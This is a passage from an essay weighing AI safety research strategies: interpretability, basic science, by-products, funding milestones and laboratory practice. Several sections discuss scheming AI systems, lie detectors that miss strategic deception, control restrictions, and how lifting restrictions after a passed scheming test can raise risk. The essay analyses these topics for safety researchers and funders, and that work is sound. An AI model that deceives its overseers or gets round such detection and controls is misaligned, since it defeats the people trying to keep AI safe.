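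Some successful pragmatic work would also have broken the time limit. Jack Lindsey's five-person group at Anthropic began one project by asking "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two without a definite goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent this character. They then had practical questions to test, such as whether strengthening it would make the model's safeguards harder for users to get round. Nanda's team thinks Lindsey's group can safely relax the rule because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement, but doubts that this is true of most readers.

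Proxy tasks can also mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review, describes Goodhart's law as a risk to the team's whole approach.

One commenter suggested an exception that would let researchers continue without a proxy task if they explained why one was hard to find and why they still expected the work to be worthwhile. The reply was that this seemed reasonable but was a high bar. The exception would suit ambitious interpretability quite well, since its supporters can say which measures they lack, but they would still have to show that more work was likely to produce those measures.

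### Protecting basic science

Other critics think the demand for results is a mistake. Richard Ngo, replying to Nanda's team, argues that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would pay off within ten years, and trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

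*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes a similar case with the history of glass. In 1600, glassmakers on the Venetian island of Murano were making lenses for spectacles. In 1609, Galileo used Murano glass to build a telescope that magnified twenty times, and he used it to show Venice's senators ships far out at sea. The senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

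A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, because he had been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and revised the essay. The story also fits the pragmatic approach better than it first appears to, because other people had developed lenses and telescopes for practical purposes, and Galileo could turn his towards the sky with little extra effort. The story is a good argument for letting researchers explore with tools they already have, but a weaker one for spending many years on a tool with no earlier use.

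These examples also leave out the curious people who found nothing, so a funder can't use them to estimate how often undirected research succeeds. Shah replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from gradual improvements. Nanda's team accepts that basic science may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs, and thinks some of the field should do it. But the team expects that too many researchers already choose it because they enjoy it. If so, an additional researcher should do something more practical, even if basic science is very valuable.

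Part of this disagreement is about goals. Bau thinks it is worth finding out what thinking is even if the answer has no practical use, and he thinks helping people understand AI matters more than detecting deception. Nanda's team mainly wants advanced AI to go well. A funder with Bau's goals could reasonably support much more basic science than one with the team's goals, even if the two funders agreed on how likely each project was to succeed.

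Formal verification does not need this argument, because researchers know what they would do with a proof that a system was safe. A funder can therefore reasonably ask for evidence that they are getting closer to one.

### Benefits without full success

Hard strategies can also produce useful things along the way, such as secure software or proofs that let rivals check that an agreement is being kept. For example, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that a company could prove cryptographically that it had kept a training run below an agreed size, without revealing anything else about the run.

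Suppose option A also has a 50% chance of producing a by-product worth 0.5. That raises its chance × value from 0.5 to 0.75, and the value of the next researcher from 0.01 to 0.015. Even if the main goal were impossible, the next researcher on A would still be worth 0.005, about four times as much as on B.

But this comparison is too generous if other people are already working on the same by-product. If the by-product is secure software and 5,000 people elsewhere are trying to produce it, one more person adds only about 0.00005. The figure of 50 researchers on A applies only to benefits that nobody else is trying to provide. Proofs that let rivals check an agreement about AI may be one such benefit, but fixing faults in ordinary software usually isn't.

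### How a hard strategy can do harm

The most direct danger is false reassurance. Suppose again that one advanced system in ten is a schemer, and that a company keeps all its systems under restrictions that prevent 90% of the catastrophes schemers would cause. If an unrestricted schemer always causes a catastrophe, the risk from each system is 10% × 10% = 1%. The company then adopts a fairly good test, which catches 80% of schemers. It scraps every system that fails and lifts the restrictions on those that pass. Now 2% of the systems it tested are unrestricted schemers, so the risk has doubled from 1% to 2%.

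The test would have reduced the risk to 0.2% if the company had kept the restrictions. The harm comes from dropping them after a reassuring result, and managers who forget which assumptions a proof depends on could make the same mistake.

As Segerie warned, understanding AI better can also help people make it more powerful. Some critics expect interpretability to reveal inefficiencies in a network before it reveals dangerous aims. Suppose a safety method will take 10 years and dangerous AI will arrive in 8. If a discovery makes both kinds of research 25% faster, the safety method will take 8 years but dangerous AI will arrive in 6.4, so the method will still be too late. The discovery would help only if it sped up safety research considerably more. Another commenter on the essay by Nanda's team similarly argues against relying on curiosity, which helped drive AI progress.

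Ngo takes nearly the opposite view. He considers mechanistic interpretability one of only about two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good, because its researchers are trying to understand something fundamental. He is unsure whether most other areas help or do harm. Shah answered that almost any action could backfire, and that the practical work he favours still reduces risk substantially on average. Neither offered measurements, so a funder can't settle the matter by comparing track records. Researchers can reduce the chance of doing harm by checking, before they publish, whether a discovery would help capability research more than safety research.

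Hard strategies can also take talented people away from better work. Anyone who works on A can't work on B, although in the invented example that loss is only 0.0012 for an average researcher. Someone who would be more than about eight times as productive on B as on A should work on B. Differences that large are plausible between, say, an expert in proof assistants and a skilled experimenter who has never used one.

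### Funders, laboratories and new researchers

A funder can make a hard strategy more likely to succeed before the deadline by supporting measures that allow more time for it. If better policy raised strategy A's chance of arriving in time from 20% to 40%, each researcher's work on it would become twice as valuable. Funders of slow research therefore have an additional reason to support such measures.

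Funders can also agree on milestones before the work begins. Suppose a funder of A chooses one for the next three years, such as an interpretable version of GPT-1, which Gao considers achievable. She thinks the researchers have a 60% chance of reaching it if A will eventually succeed, and a 10% chance if it won't. With a 20% chance that success would come in time, her estimates should change as follows:

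| | Chance that A succeeds | Best number of people on A, out of 550 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deadline for the milestone | 5% | 79 |
| If the researchers reach it | 24% | 244 |
| If they miss it | 2.3% | 39 |

A missed milestone is therefore a reason to shrink the programme, but not to close it. If returns are logarithmic, the first few people in a field remain valuable even when its chance of success is low. The funder should stop funding it completely if she learns that the goal is impossible, or if the project has a minimum size that it can no longer reach.

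The milestone also has to be one that researchers are less likely to reach if the strategy is going to fail. AI systems will probably keep improving at writing proofs whether or not anyone can specify harm, so that progress is weak evidence that guaranteed safe AI will work. A better milestone would be a verified controller that kept a real power grid safe for a year without rejecting most of the useful actions an AI proposed. For interpretability, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests a test of whether researchers have explained a network's features. They use their explanations to predict when each feature will be active, replace the real activity with the predictions, and check whether the model still performs as well.

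An AI laboratory must decide within months whether to release a model, so most of its interpretability work needs to help with that decision. It also has new models and a lot of computing power, which makes some ambitious projects easier there than anywhere else. A reader of Gao's essay was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking different approaches, as long as both kept publishing their results.

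A laboratory should rely more on a method if it finds faults that colleagues have planted and that simpler methods miss, especially if the people using it don't know what they are looking for. If training removes the warning signs but leaves the faults, the laboratory should rely on the method less. In either case, it should keep its other safeguards until it has evidence that the method can replace them.

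A new researcher can't fund a team or wait three years for a milestone, so skills and quick feedback matter more. Nanda's team recommends that people early in their careers start with a tentative proxy task, explore it for a few days and change it if necessary. It advises anyone who has validated nothing interesting after several rounds of free exploration to consider more focused work, partly because focused work builds the judgement that exploration requires. Someone drawn to ambitious interpretability could start by trying to predict a small network's mistakes from its weights. If the predictions keep proving correct on networks that nobody has explained before, that is a good reason to continue.
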